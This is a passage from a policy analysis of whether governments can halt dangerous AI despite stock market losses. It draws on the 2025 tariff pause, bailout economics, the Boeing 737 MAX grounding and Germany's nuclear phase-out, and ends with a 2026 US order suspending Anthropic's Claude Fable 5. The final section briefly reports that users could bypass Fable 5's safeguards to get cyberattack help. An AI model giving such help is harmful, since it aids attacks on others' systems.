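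Trump paused only some of the tariffs. He kept the 10 percent tariff, as Weisz (2025) notes in *The Truth will set tariffs free*, and raised the tariff on China. An administration under similar pressure over AI might narrow a halt instead of ending it, for example by letting companies use their existing models while still banning training.

Many observers thought bonds had forced the retreat. Two days later, the economist Jeremy Stein (2025) wrote that "there can be little doubt" that worries about the bond market drove the pause. Tully (2025) argued in *Why bond yields, not crashing stocks, were the 'pain point'* that Trump had not seemed especially bothered by the fall in shares and had long cared more about the ten-year yield. The order of events fits this view. Trump held out through most of the fall in shares, insisting that his policies would never change, and gave way soon after Treasuries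 began to fall sharply.

*Inside Trump's tariff retreat*, by CNN's Liptak, Zeleny and colleagues, gives the fullest account of that Wednesday. According to three people familiar with the matter, the Treasury's alarm about the bond market was a central factor in the tariff pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised it with Trump in a meeting just before the announcement. Higher yields increase the government's borrowing costs, and officials feared that foreign buyers were abandoning US debt. Trump told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and had seen people "getting a little queasy."

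Falling shares may also have mattered. According to the same account, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles told Trump that the market rout was using up political capital he would need later, since angry constituents were calling their representatives. Business executives were calling as well. Trump also took credit for the record rise in shares that followed his announcement of the pause. Accounts from unnamed officials may favor the advisers who talked to reporters, and Trump's statement that he watched the bond market doesn't rule out other influences. A week of falling shares had probably built up opposition to the tariffs, and the fall in Treasuries then made it look dangerous to wait any longer before pausing them.

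Bonds might not react to an AI halt as they did to the tariffs. Tariffs raise import prices and can drive away the foreigners who lend to the United States. A halt would look more like an ordinary threat to growth, which usually makes Treasuries more attractive. Using daily data going back to 1972, Acharya and Laarits (2026) found that investors typically valued the safety of long-term Treasuries more when shares fell, but that April 2025 was an exception. If Treasuries behaved normally after a halt, the government could borrow more cheaply during the crash, and a president would not face the bond-market pressure that seems to have mattered most in 2025. That could change if hedge funds had to sell Treasuries to repay loans, or if foreigners who had bought American AI shares took their money home.

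Trump's retreat was also unusually easy. He could suspend the tariffs with a social media post, and he was rewarded within hours when stock prices rose. A halt imposed by executive order would be as easy to lift. Repealing a halt written into law would require a majority in both chambers of Congress, as the 2008 rescue did, and the halt's supporters would have time to respond.

### Why governments break promises not to rescue

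Economists call a policy time inconsistent if a government gains by promising it in advance but no longer wants to carry it out when the time comes. Government promises about bailouts are an example.

Suppose a bank can make either safe loans that earn its owners $10 million a year or risky loans that earn them $20 million in four years out of five and fail in the fifth. The government has promised never to rescue the bank.

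| Outcome | Owners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | gain $10 million | no loss |
| Risky loans succeed | gain $20 million | no loss |
| Risky loans fail, government rescues the bank | no gain or loss | lose $30 million |
| Risky loans fail, government refuses | lose $60 million | lose $100 million |

If the owners believe the promise of no rescue, risky loans are worth an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = $4 million a year to them, and they choose the safe loans. But once risky loans have failed, a rescue costs the public $30 million and a refusal costs it $100 million, so the government pays. The owners can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise. If they expect a rescue, risky loans are worth 0.8 × 20 = $16 million a year, more than the safe ones, so they choose the risky loans. This is moral hazard, and it costs the public an average of 0.2 × 30 = $6 million a year.

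A government could refuse the rescue once so that its next promise not to bail companies out is believable. Refusing would cost an extra $70 million now and save $6 million a year afterwards, so it would take almost 12 years to pay off, and few officials stay in office that long. After 2008, Congress changed bank resolution law to make refusals less costly. Officials have since made similar no-bailout pledges about AI companies.

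The bank in the example fails alone, but a Bank of England working paper by Acharya and Yorulmazer considers banks that can fail together. If one bank fails while the others are healthy, a competitor can buy it, and the public loses little. In the example, a sale might cut the cost of refusing a rescue from $100 million to $10 million, so the government would refuse. If many banks fail at once, few healthy ones are left to buy them, so the government rescues some or all of the failed banks. Each bank is therefore safer making the same bets as its competitors. Acharya and Yorulmazer call this the "too many to fail" problem.

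Farhi and Tirole, in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result for help that governments cannot aim at particular companies, such as lower interest rates. Cutting rates distorts the whole economy by about the same amount however many banks need help. A cut therefore isn't worth making for one troubled bank, but it is worth making when most banks have borrowed heavily and are in trouble together. As a result, banks do better by borrowing heavily when others do.

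The result applies fairly well to AI developers, because a halt causes far larger market losses if it has to cover all of them. Developers may copy each other for ordinary competitive reasons, and no evidence suggests that they do it to avoid a halt, but the effect on the government is the same either way. Market losses from a halt would be smallest while only one company has the dangerous capability.

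Halting a dangerous model prevents harm right away, whereas refusing to bail out a bank on the day it fails benefits the public only by making the government's future promises more believable. A government that expected the model to do more damage than the market crash would therefore have good reason to carry out a promised halt even if it didn't care about its reputation. It would be most tempted to back down when the market loss is immediate but the danger is uncertain or would arrive after the next election.

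Rescues also have political costs. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the bank rescue for Congress, found that the Treasury had extended the program mainly to prolong its implicit guarantee of the financial system, but that public anger had increasingly limited what the Treasury could do. A president who let a dangerous model run to protect share prices could face similar anger if the model caused harm.

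### What the Federal Reserve can do

When a policy makes shares fall, the central bank can try to limit the damage by lowering interest rates, even if the policy stays in place. The US Federal Reserve has tended to cut rates when shares fall. Since 1994, a 10 percent fall in shares has predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points at its next meeting and a total of 1.27 points later, according to NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?* Investors call this expected support the "Fed put," after the put option, a contract that protects its owner against falling prices.

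The Fed might have been responding to a weak economy that also pushed shares down. *The Economics of the Fed Put* (Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) examined this possibility by analyzing the text of the Fed's policy documents. It found that policymakers paid attention to the stock market, and that negative mentions of it predicted rate cuts. They worried mainly about the effect of stock wealth on household spending. They also used share prices to forecast the economy, but this mattered less. The published version of the paper reports little evidence that the Fed responded more strongly than the market's effect on expected growth would justify.

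If the same pattern held after an AI halt, a 27 percent fall in the whole market would predict an interest rate cut of about 0.9 percentage points at the Fed's next meeting and 3.4 points in all. This is a rough extrapolation from crashes with other causes. The full cut would be possible only if rates started high enough, and the Fed could cut less if inflation were high. But it could cut rates while the safety order stayed in force.

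Rate cuts work less well when lenders are afraid to lend. In September 2008 the Fed was already supplying banks with money on an unprecedented scale, but an observer told CNNMoney that the money was "not getting further downstream" (*Credit markets remain tight*, 2008). If a halt caused defaults on data center debt, the Fed and the Treasury would probably have to support lenders directly as well. Farhi and Tirole's argument also applies, because investors who count on rate cuts after a crash may borrow more to buy AI shares, which would make the crash worse.

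Even if the Fed prevented a recession, it could not restore the profits that AI shareholders had expected from the halted models. Those shareholders would still have a reason to lobby against the halt, and in 2008 people with large losses had little trouble reaching their representatives.

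## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020

In March 2019 governments around the world grounded the 737 MAX, the best-selling product of Boeing, which had the largest weight in the Dow Jones index. This was a safety decision, unlike the bank rescue and the tariffs, and US officials kept it in force for 20 months as costs rose. Of the three kinds of halt, the grounding most resembles withdrawing an AI model.

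### Two crashes and a late US order

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command. The software relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way, killing 157 more, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

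China grounded the plane on March 11. By the next day Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had done the same. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX, let it keep flying. On the evening of March 12 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft." Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had telephoned President Trump to assure him the plane was safe.

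On the morning of March 13, Boeing presented new evidence to Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety. The two planes had moved in similar ways before crashing, and a part from the Ethiopian wreckage showed that the wing flaps were retracted, the position in which MCAS operates. Bahrami told congressional investigators that he walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet." The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m., with Boeing's public support.

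Engineers found more problems during the grounding, which many people had expected to end with a quick software fix. Wiring was too close together in about 12 places, and new software stopped the flight computers from starting properly. Boeing also found debris such as rags and tools in about half of the undelivered planes it inspected. It was still building 42 planes a month and parking them in December 2019, when the new FAA administrator, Stephen Dickson, told the company its timetable was unrealistic. Boeing then announced it would stop production in January 2020. Production restarted in May, and the FAA cleared the plane to fly on November 18, 2020. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

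### What the grounding cost

| Date | Event | Boeing share price at close |
|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2019 | Last trading day before the second crash | $423 |
| March 12, 2019 | Many countries have grounded the MAX | $375 |
| March 13, 2019 | The FAA grounds it | $377 |
| December 31, 2019 | Boeing is about to stop production | $326 |
| March 20, 2020 | Low point of the pandemic crash | $95 |
| November 18, 2020 | The FAA lifts the grounding | $203 |

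Boeing's shares lost 11 percent in the two trading days after the second crash, then rose slightly on the day the FAA grounded the plane. Investors already knew that other countries had grounded it, and they probably expected the halt to be short. US airlines also operated only 74 of the 387 MAX planes in service. The FAA's decision therefore cost shareholders much less that day than it would have if the United States had acted first.

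Boeing made up about 11 percent of the Dow but only about 1 percent of the S&P 500. The Dow weights companies by share price, so a company with expensive shares counts for more than its market capitalization would justify. Between March 8 and the end of 2019, Boeing's stock fell 23 percent while the S&P 500 rose 18 percent.

That fall cost shareholders about $55 billion. At two to five cents of spending per dollar lost, the range used earlier for AI, it would have reduced household spending by $1.1 billion to $2.8 billion a year. The smallest loss in the AI estimate, $12.7 trillion, is more than 200 times the loss to Boeing's shareholders. Boeing's case is therefore weak evidence of how officials would respond to a loss that most households noticed.

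Boeing earned more than $10 billion in 2018 and lost $636 million in 2019, its first annual loss since 1997. In January 2020 it put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, including compensation to airlines. MAX deliveries fell from 256 in 2018 to 57 in 2019 and 27 in 2020. Boeing lost another $11.9 billion in 2020, though the pandemic accounts for much of that loss and much of the collapse in its share price.

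The production stop also led a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, which built most of the plane's body, to lay off 2,800 workers in January 2020. That month Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that Boeing's troubles could reduce US growth in 2020 by as much as half a percentage point, or about $100 billion. Private forecasters also predicted a loss of half a point, but generally in the annualized growth rate for the first quarter alone. That is an eighth of a percent of one quarter's output, or about $7 billion. The pandemic then made it impossible to tell which estimate was right.

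Even Mnuchin's figure is less than half of the 1.3 percent of GDP that ending AI investment might directly remove. Still, the FAA kept the plane grounded while the Treasury secretary was warning about growth at the start of an election year. Keeping it grounded is better evidence that a halt can survive economic pressure than the original order, which officials gave when hardly anyone foresaw the cost.

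### Why the halt was possible

The deaths probably mattered most in the grounding. Two nearly new planes of the same model had crashed within five months, and by March 13 investigators could point to a likely common cause. Passengers were asking airlines which plane they would be flying on. Boeing and the airlines would have lost customers if the MAX had kept flying, even if no government had ordered it grounded.

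The foreign groundings made it easier for the United States to act. China had about a quarter of the MAX fleet but little of the financial exposure, since Boeing's factories and most of its shareholders were elsewhere. By the time other countries had acted, most of the MAX planes Boeing had sold were already grounded, and the FAA was risking its reputation by holding out. A country with little financial stake in a dangerous industry may find it easier to act first, although it can only stop the product on its own territory.

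The FAA also had clear legal authority to ground an aircraft by emergency order without waiting for Congress or a court, as it had done with the DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 787 in 2013. Airlines could usually find replacements. Southwest, the largest US operator of the MAX, had 34 in a fleet of about 750, so it canceled some flights and kept the rest of its network running.

Officials could also ground the MAX without much risk of bankrupting Boeing, although the loss was large. Its commercial airplane division brought in less than half of its revenue in 2019, and the rest came mainly from defense and services. In early 2020 banks lent the company more than $13 billion.

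### Boeing's influence on its regulator

The FAA explained its delay in grounding the 737 MAX in March 2019 by saying that it made decisions based on data and that no foreign regulator had given it data that justified a grounding. This fits Bahrami's account that he recommended a grounding as soon as he saw the evidence. No public document shows that Muilenburg's call to Trump or Boeing's share price held up the order, although the delay looks like evidence that Boeing was too important to stop. The FAA did, however, require proof that the plane was dangerous, which it got from the manufacturer, when it could have required proof that the plane was safe.

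The FAA's record between the two crashes is more damaging. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software. In February 2019 an FAA office drafted a review that found no rule violations in how Boeing had certified MCAS. On March 1, nine days before the second crash, the FAA agreed to evaluate Boeing's proposal to train pilots on the revised system with written material alone, but warned that this might not be enough.

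The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The FAA had authorized some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, and several of them failed to pass on important information about the MAX. In other cases, FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought it delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49 percent believed safety concerns would not be addressed.

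The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. Even if they were right, the rules had allowed an unsafe plane into service. The dependence the committee described came from Boeing's technical knowledge and its close relations with FAA managers. Both can make a regulator reluctant to act even when the stock market is calm, so protecting officials from market pressure would not by itself make a halt likely.

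### How Boeing avoided a conviction

Boeing's importance did more to protect the company than the MAX. The government tried to keep Boeing in business while keeping its main product out of service. In March 2020, with the pandemic emptying airports, Boeing asked for at least $60 billion in public and private support for aerospace manufacturers. Trump said that the government had to help the company. Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for businesses critical to national security, a provision widely understood to be meant for Boeing. Boeing never took the loans, and instead raised $25 billion from private investors after the Federal Reserve promised to support the corporate bond market. Officials offered this help because of the pandemic, but the grounding had increased Boeing's need for it.

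In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million.

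The department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by not setting up an adequate anti-fraud program. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because it gave Boeing a veto over the choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department stopped seeking a conviction and signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing promised another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and it could choose its own compliance consultant, as Fortune (2025) reported.

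O'Connor, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, because precedent gave him almost no power to refuse. But he wrote in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025) that the deal did not secure "the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." He called the government's worry about losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing had already confessed. The victims' families were divided. According to Fortune (2025), prosecutors said the families of 110 victims either wanted to resolve the case before trial or did not oppose the deal.

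The Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected the other families' challenge on March 31, 2026, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal, and that the families' objections to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because that agreement was no longer in force. Their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had called the same challenge premature in 2023. The court declined to rehear the case in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement. Civil suits also continue, and in August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded one victim's family $29 million, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max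 victim's family* (2026).

O'Connor's order did not discuss harm to the economy as a reason for dismissal. US Attorney General Eric Holder had openly raised that concern about large banks in March 2013, when he told senators that some had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the national or even the world economy. Three months earlier, the Justice Department had settled a money-laundering case against HSBC for $1.9 billion without a conviction. Prosecutors also had the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after it was indicted and convicted in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

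Holder soon said that no bank was too big to prosecute, and later cases partly supported him. In 2015 Citicorp and JPMorgan Chase pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency markets. Both stayed in business, helped by regulators' waivers of some of the automatic penalties for a conviction. Those penalties were a greater danger to the banks than the guilty pleas themselves, and officials could waive them in advance.

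Boeing faced a similar risk, because a conviction can cost a company its federal contracts, which brought in more than a third of Boeing's revenue. Prosecutors may have considered this when they chose to settle, but they did not rule out a conviction, since they were ready to accept a guilty plea in 2024. The government kept Boeing's main product grounded for 20 months, but it never pursued a penalty likely to put the company out of business.

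Halting a product without destroying the company that makes it would be harder with some AI developers than it was with Boeing. Alphabet could lose its best model and still earn money from advertising, much as Boeing still earned money from defense work and services. A specialized developer such as Anthropic earns its money from its models, so a long halt to all of them could destroy the company.

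### How an AI halt would differ

Engineers knew what had gone wrong with the MAX and what Boeing had to fix, so investors had reason to expect it to fly again. If a government halted an AI system because nobody knew how to make it safe, investors wouldn't know when to expect it back, and share prices could fall further than Boeing's did. Airlines could also switch to older planes without the fault, whereas competing AI models might share the same danger.

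The biggest difference from a halt to AI is that 346 people had died before the United States grounded the MAX. Governments that want to prevent an AI disaster would have to act on test results or forecasts, possibly before anyone had been hurt. The FAA had such a forecast in December 2018, supported by one crash, and still did not ground the plane.

The FAA acted faster the next time. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded similar planes the next day and kept them out of service for almost three weeks. The earlier crashes had probably made it less willing to wait for proof. A first serious AI accident might likewise make a regulator quicker to act on later ones, provided people could recover from the first.

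## Germany's closure of its nuclear plants, 2011–2023

Germany took its oldest nuclear reactors offline in March 2011, within days of the Fukushima disaster in Japan, and closed the last of its 17 reactors in April 2023. Listed companies owned most of the plants, which were lawful and profitable. Germany began the closures after an accident in another country, whereas the United States grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes.

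### From the Fukushima accident to the last closures

Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that let each plant produce a fixed amount of electricity before closing, based on a working life of about 32 years. The law set no closing dates. Angela Merkel, who became chancellor in 2005, had written in 1998 that the country could not afford to abandon nuclear energy. In December 2010 her government raised the allowances, extending the reactors' lives by 12 years on average.

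On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted down. *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011) traces the German response. At 4:05 p.m. on March 14, the government announced a three-month suspension of the lifetime extension for nuclear plants. The next day it confirmed that the seven reactors that had started up before 1981 would shut down for safety checks. An eighth, Krümmel, was already offline because of earlier faults.

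On June 30 parliament voted to make the closures permanent. The eight reactors never restarted, and the other nine received fixed closing dates. One closed in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and three closed at the end of 2021. The last three were due to close in December 2022, but Russia's cuts to gas deliveries that year had caused a severe energy crisis, and the government let them run three and a half months longer, until April 15, 2023.

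### Losses for shareholders and towns

Betzer and colleagues estimated how share prices would have moved without the news, based on how each company's shares usually moved with the market. The three listed operators, E.ON, RWE and EnBW, lost €4.4 billion of market capitalization on March 14. After 20 trading days their loss was €2.1 billion, and shareholders in German renewable energy companies had gained €1.9 billion, which offset most of the loss to the operators' shareholders.

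The accident itself probably caused some of the operators' losses. The government made its announcement with less than an hour and a half of trading left that day. Over the 20 days, French power companies did worse than German ones relative to the market, even though France kept its reactors. But investors may not yet have believed that a three-month suspension would become permanent.

The losses over the whole year were much larger, as the annual reports of E.ON (*2011 Annual Report*, 2012) and RWE (*Annual Report 2011*, 2012) show:

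| | E.ON | RWE |
|---|---|---|
| Share price, end of 2010 | €22.94 | €49.89 |
| Share price, end of 2011 | €16.67 | €27.15 |
| Market capitalization, end of 2010 | €43.7 billion | €28.0 billion |
| Market capitalization, end of 2011 | €31.8 billion | €16.6 billion |
| Return for 2011, including dividends | −23% | −41% |

Germany's main stock index, the DAX, lost 15 percent that year, mostly because of the euro debt crisis. If E.ON and RWE shares had fallen only as much, their shareholders would have been about €11 billion better off. Part of that difference reflects problems other than the reactor closures, such as unprofitable gas contracts. E.ON also wrote down about €3 billion on businesses elsewhere in Europe, while DW (2012) put E.ON's loss from the closures at €2.5 billion. RWE's results were reduced by €1.3 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Utility hit by upheaval in nuclear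 policy*. In a statement to the German parliament, the economist Heinz-J. Bontrup blamed the companies themselves, arguing that they had relied on their market power and lobbied to preserve the status quo instead of changing their strategy.

Eleven billion euros was about 0.4 percent of Germany's GDP, so the phase-out, like Boeing's case, is weak evidence of how officials would respond to a loss as large as the one estimated for AI.

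But the losses did reach public budgets. About 100 local authorities owned RWE shares and used the dividends to help pay for services. A holding company that pooled many of these shares owned 16 percent of RWE at the end of 2010 and 15 percent a year later. RWE cut its dividend from €3.50 to €2.00 a share for 2011, which would have reduced the holding company's dividend income from about €300 million to €185 million. In 2016 RWE canceled the dividend on its ordinary shares. The city of Essen, which was already cutting spending, had been counting on that money (DW, *RWE leaves shareholders in the lurch*, 2016). After a second year without a dividend, Essen considered selling its stake (Clean Energy Wire, *City of Essen considers withdrawing from RWE*, 2017).

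The towns' resistance to a closure is clearest in a later dispute over coal. In 2019 the head of their shareholder association urged RWE to "take a tough stance" in negotiations over closing coal plants, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Municipal shareholders tell RWE to take hard line in coal compensation talks*. He wanted adequate compensation. A government can provide that more easily than it can promise to keep dangerous plants open. Public pension funds that own AI shares might also demand compensation.

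Other public owners behaved differently. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, fought the phase-out in Germany's Constitutional Court and in international arbitration. The state of Baden-Württemberg had bought about 45 percent of EnBW months before Fukushima, yet the government its voters elected in March 2011 supported the phase-out.

### Ten years of lawsuits

The March order had a weak legal basis. State authorities issued the shutdown orders at the federal government's request. In early April, RWE sued over its two reactors at Biblis, arguing that they met every safety standard. Within days, four Social Democratic state justice ministers called the legal position uncertain and asked for a new law (Saxony-Anhalt Ministry of Justice, *Justizminister fordern Rechtsklarheit zum Atom-Moratorium und neues Atomgesetz*, 2011).

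A court in Kassel later found that the state of Hesse had closed Biblis without the required hearing and justification. According to Clean Energy Wire (2015), a news service on German energy policy, the three listed operators claimed €875 million for the three-month suspension: €380 million for E.ON, €260 million for EnBW and €235 million for RWE. Courts dismissed E.ON's and EnBW's claims in 2016 because neither company had challenged the orders in 2011.

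Much more money depended on the constitutional challenge to the summer's law, over which the companies sought more than €15 billion. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. In a press release on the Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act (2016), the court explained that the closures were not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the companies' property. It also held that parliament could respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors. Lawmakers may give weight to events that change only people's awareness of the risk when a high-risk technology depends on public acceptance.

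The state owed nothing for the extra 12 years themselves. The companies had done nothing to earn them, and had had only three months to rely on them. But the court required a settlement in two situations:

- Two companies could not use up their 2002 allowances before the new closing dates. Those allowances deserved stronger protection because they were themselves compensation for the original phase-out.
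- Some companies had invested in their plants between December 8, 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the government suspended it. They had been entitled to take parliament at its word.

The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until June 2018 to repair the law. Parliament passed an amendment that July, but the court ruled in 2020 that it had never entered into force. In March 2021 the government agreed on compensation of €1.42 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON, according to DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout*. In return, the companies dropped all their legal actions over the phase-out, as World Nuclear News reported in *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

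The state paid about €2.4 billion and spent ten years in litigation because it acted first and settled the law later. Vattenfall and RWE, the companies with unusable allowances, received 95 percent of the money. The court had noted that parliament could have avoided the unused allowances by staggering the closing dates differently, without delaying the end of the phase-out. Most of the payout seems to have resulted from a poorly designed timetable, which a few more months of drafting might have fixed while the oldest reactors stayed off.

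The state also had to refund a tax on nuclear fuel that had raised almost €6.3 billion. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 April 2017* (2017) struck down the tax because the federal government had no power to create it, so the refund is not a cost of the phase-out, although it was more than twice the compensation.

American courts would apply different rules to an AI company. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value under prohibition. Since *Penn Central* (1978), courts have usually weighed the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action. As in Germany, banning the use of a model would probably cost the government less in compensation than ordering the company to hand it over.

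### Replacement power and the waste fund

Several years' notice helped companies and grid operators prepare for the later closures. RWE knew in 2011 that its remaining reactors would close in 2017, 2021 and 2022, so it could plan staffing and new plants around those dates. Coal plants and imports covered much of the early shortfall, and wind and solar power grew over the following decade. French President Nicolas Sarkozy said in June 2011 that France would be a candidate to sell Germany electricity.

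The companies had also been saving for closure while their reactors were earning money. By 2015 they had set aside almost €40 billion, according to pv magazine's *German utilities demand financing assistance for nuclear exit* (2015). But the reserves were entries in the companies' own accounts, so if a company had gone bankrupt, taxpayers might have had to pay for its waste.

Under a 2017 agreement, the operators paid €24.1 billion into a public fund, and in return the state took over the storage of their waste. Clean Energy Wire's *Securing utility payments for the nuclear clean-up* breaks the payment into a basic amount of more than €17 billion and a 35.5 percent surcharge for the risk that costs would rise. The operators still have to dismantle their plants and package the waste.

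The agreement protects taxpayers if an operator goes bankrupt but exposes them to potentially large cost overruns. Current law calls for Germany to choose a permanent storage site by 2031, and waste would go there only in the second half of the century, according to *Very Long-Term Funding* (2024). KENFO, the foundation that runs the fund, has to earn enough on its investments to cover costs that nobody can yet estimate well. Even so, collecting the money while the companies were solvent was much safer than waiting, and it sets a precedent for making AI developers fund their own wind-down in advance.

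### Why voters supported the closures

German activists had campaigned against nuclear power since the early 1970s. The anti-nuclear organization .ausgestrahlt described in its *Rundbrief 13* how they had blocked plants, sued operators and built local groups that newcomers could join after Fukushima. The 2002 law had also made the phase-out familiar. Merkel could return to a policy that much of the country already supported, and the opposition could hardly attack her for adopting it.

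Merkel announced the suspension 13 days before an election in Baden-Württemberg, which her party had governed since 1953. The party lost, and the Greens then led a state government for the first time. At a rally outside RWE's headquarters on April 2, the activist Eckhard Stratmann-Mertens (*Redebeitrag von Eckhard Stratmann-Mertens, attac Bochum, vor dem RWE-Turm*, 2011) said that this election and another in Rhineland-Palatinate showed that most people wanted to abandon nuclear power. Many issues affect elections, but given the timing, Merkel probably considered how voters felt about nuclear power.

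The market argument depends on voters punishing a government for a halt because it costs them money. In Germany, far more voters feared nuclear power than stood to lose much on utility shares. Far more households would lose money from a halt to AI, so the public would probably need to be more worried about AI than Germans were about reactors for a halt to be politically feasible.

### Air pollution and electricity prices

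Critics argue that Germany reduced a small risk by increasing a larger one. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened if the closed reactors had kept running. It found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and it put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version (2019) estimated about $12 billion. The closures also raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at consumers' expense, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

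Defenders of the closures can reply that the European Union caps carbon emissions from power plants, so extra emissions in Germany should have meant fewer elsewhere. That is a reasonable answer on climate, although the cap was loose in those years. It does not address the harm to people who breathed the soot. A better reply is that Germany could have closed coal plants first. This criticizes the order of closures and leaves open whether the reactors should eventually have closed.

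Avoiding the risk of an accident was probably worth less than the pollution cost. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident every 700 years on average. For avoiding that risk to be worth €3 billion a year, an accident would have to cost about €2.1 trillion. German reactors may have been safer than the world average, which would raise that figure.

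If this is right, a democracy carried out a halt that did more harm than good, at least in its early years. That is a discouraging sign of how well such decisions are made, but it weakens the claim that governments never act against an industry when doing so causes serious harm. However, most of the people harmed by the pollution could not know that the phase-out was the cause, whereas shareholders in AI companies would see their losses immediately.

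### How reactors differ from AI models

Germany's reactor closures were easier to enforce than the withdrawal of an AI model would be. Inspectors could see that a reactor was off, and its owner could not restart it in secret. A model's weights, unlike a reactor, can be copied and run elsewhere, so a government that withdraws a model has to worry about every copy.

Germany also didn't need other countries to close their reactors. French reactors near the border still posed some danger, but France gained no power over Germany by running them, and they could supply electricity that Germany no longer produced. A rival's AI model, by contrast, might give the rival a military or economic advantage. Even if share prices did not fall, officials would face the objection that halting AI at home only lets the rival get ahead.

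The timetable for the closures is more encouraging. Germany shut its oldest reactors within days and gave the rest between four and twelve years to close. A government could similarly stop the most dangerous AI training at once and set later dates for other systems, provided the danger was growing slowly enough to allow the delay.

Under the compensation rulings, German companies had a claim for their investments because parliament had just encouraged them to expect 12 more years of operation. This suggests that if a government tells AI investors now that it may prohibit certain systems, they will find it harder to argue later that they relied on its permission.

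## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic shut down its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the US government barred foreigners from using them. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days, and Anthropic was preparing for an initial public offering. Unlike in the 737 MAX case, US officials acted on a warning, before anyone had reported serious harm.

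### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order asking, but not requiring, developers to show the government their strongest models before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

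The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help that might be useful in cyberattacks.

The first demand seems to have come by telephone. The newsletter Augment Pulse describes a call at about 1 p.m. that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the written order. That order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were off by midnight.

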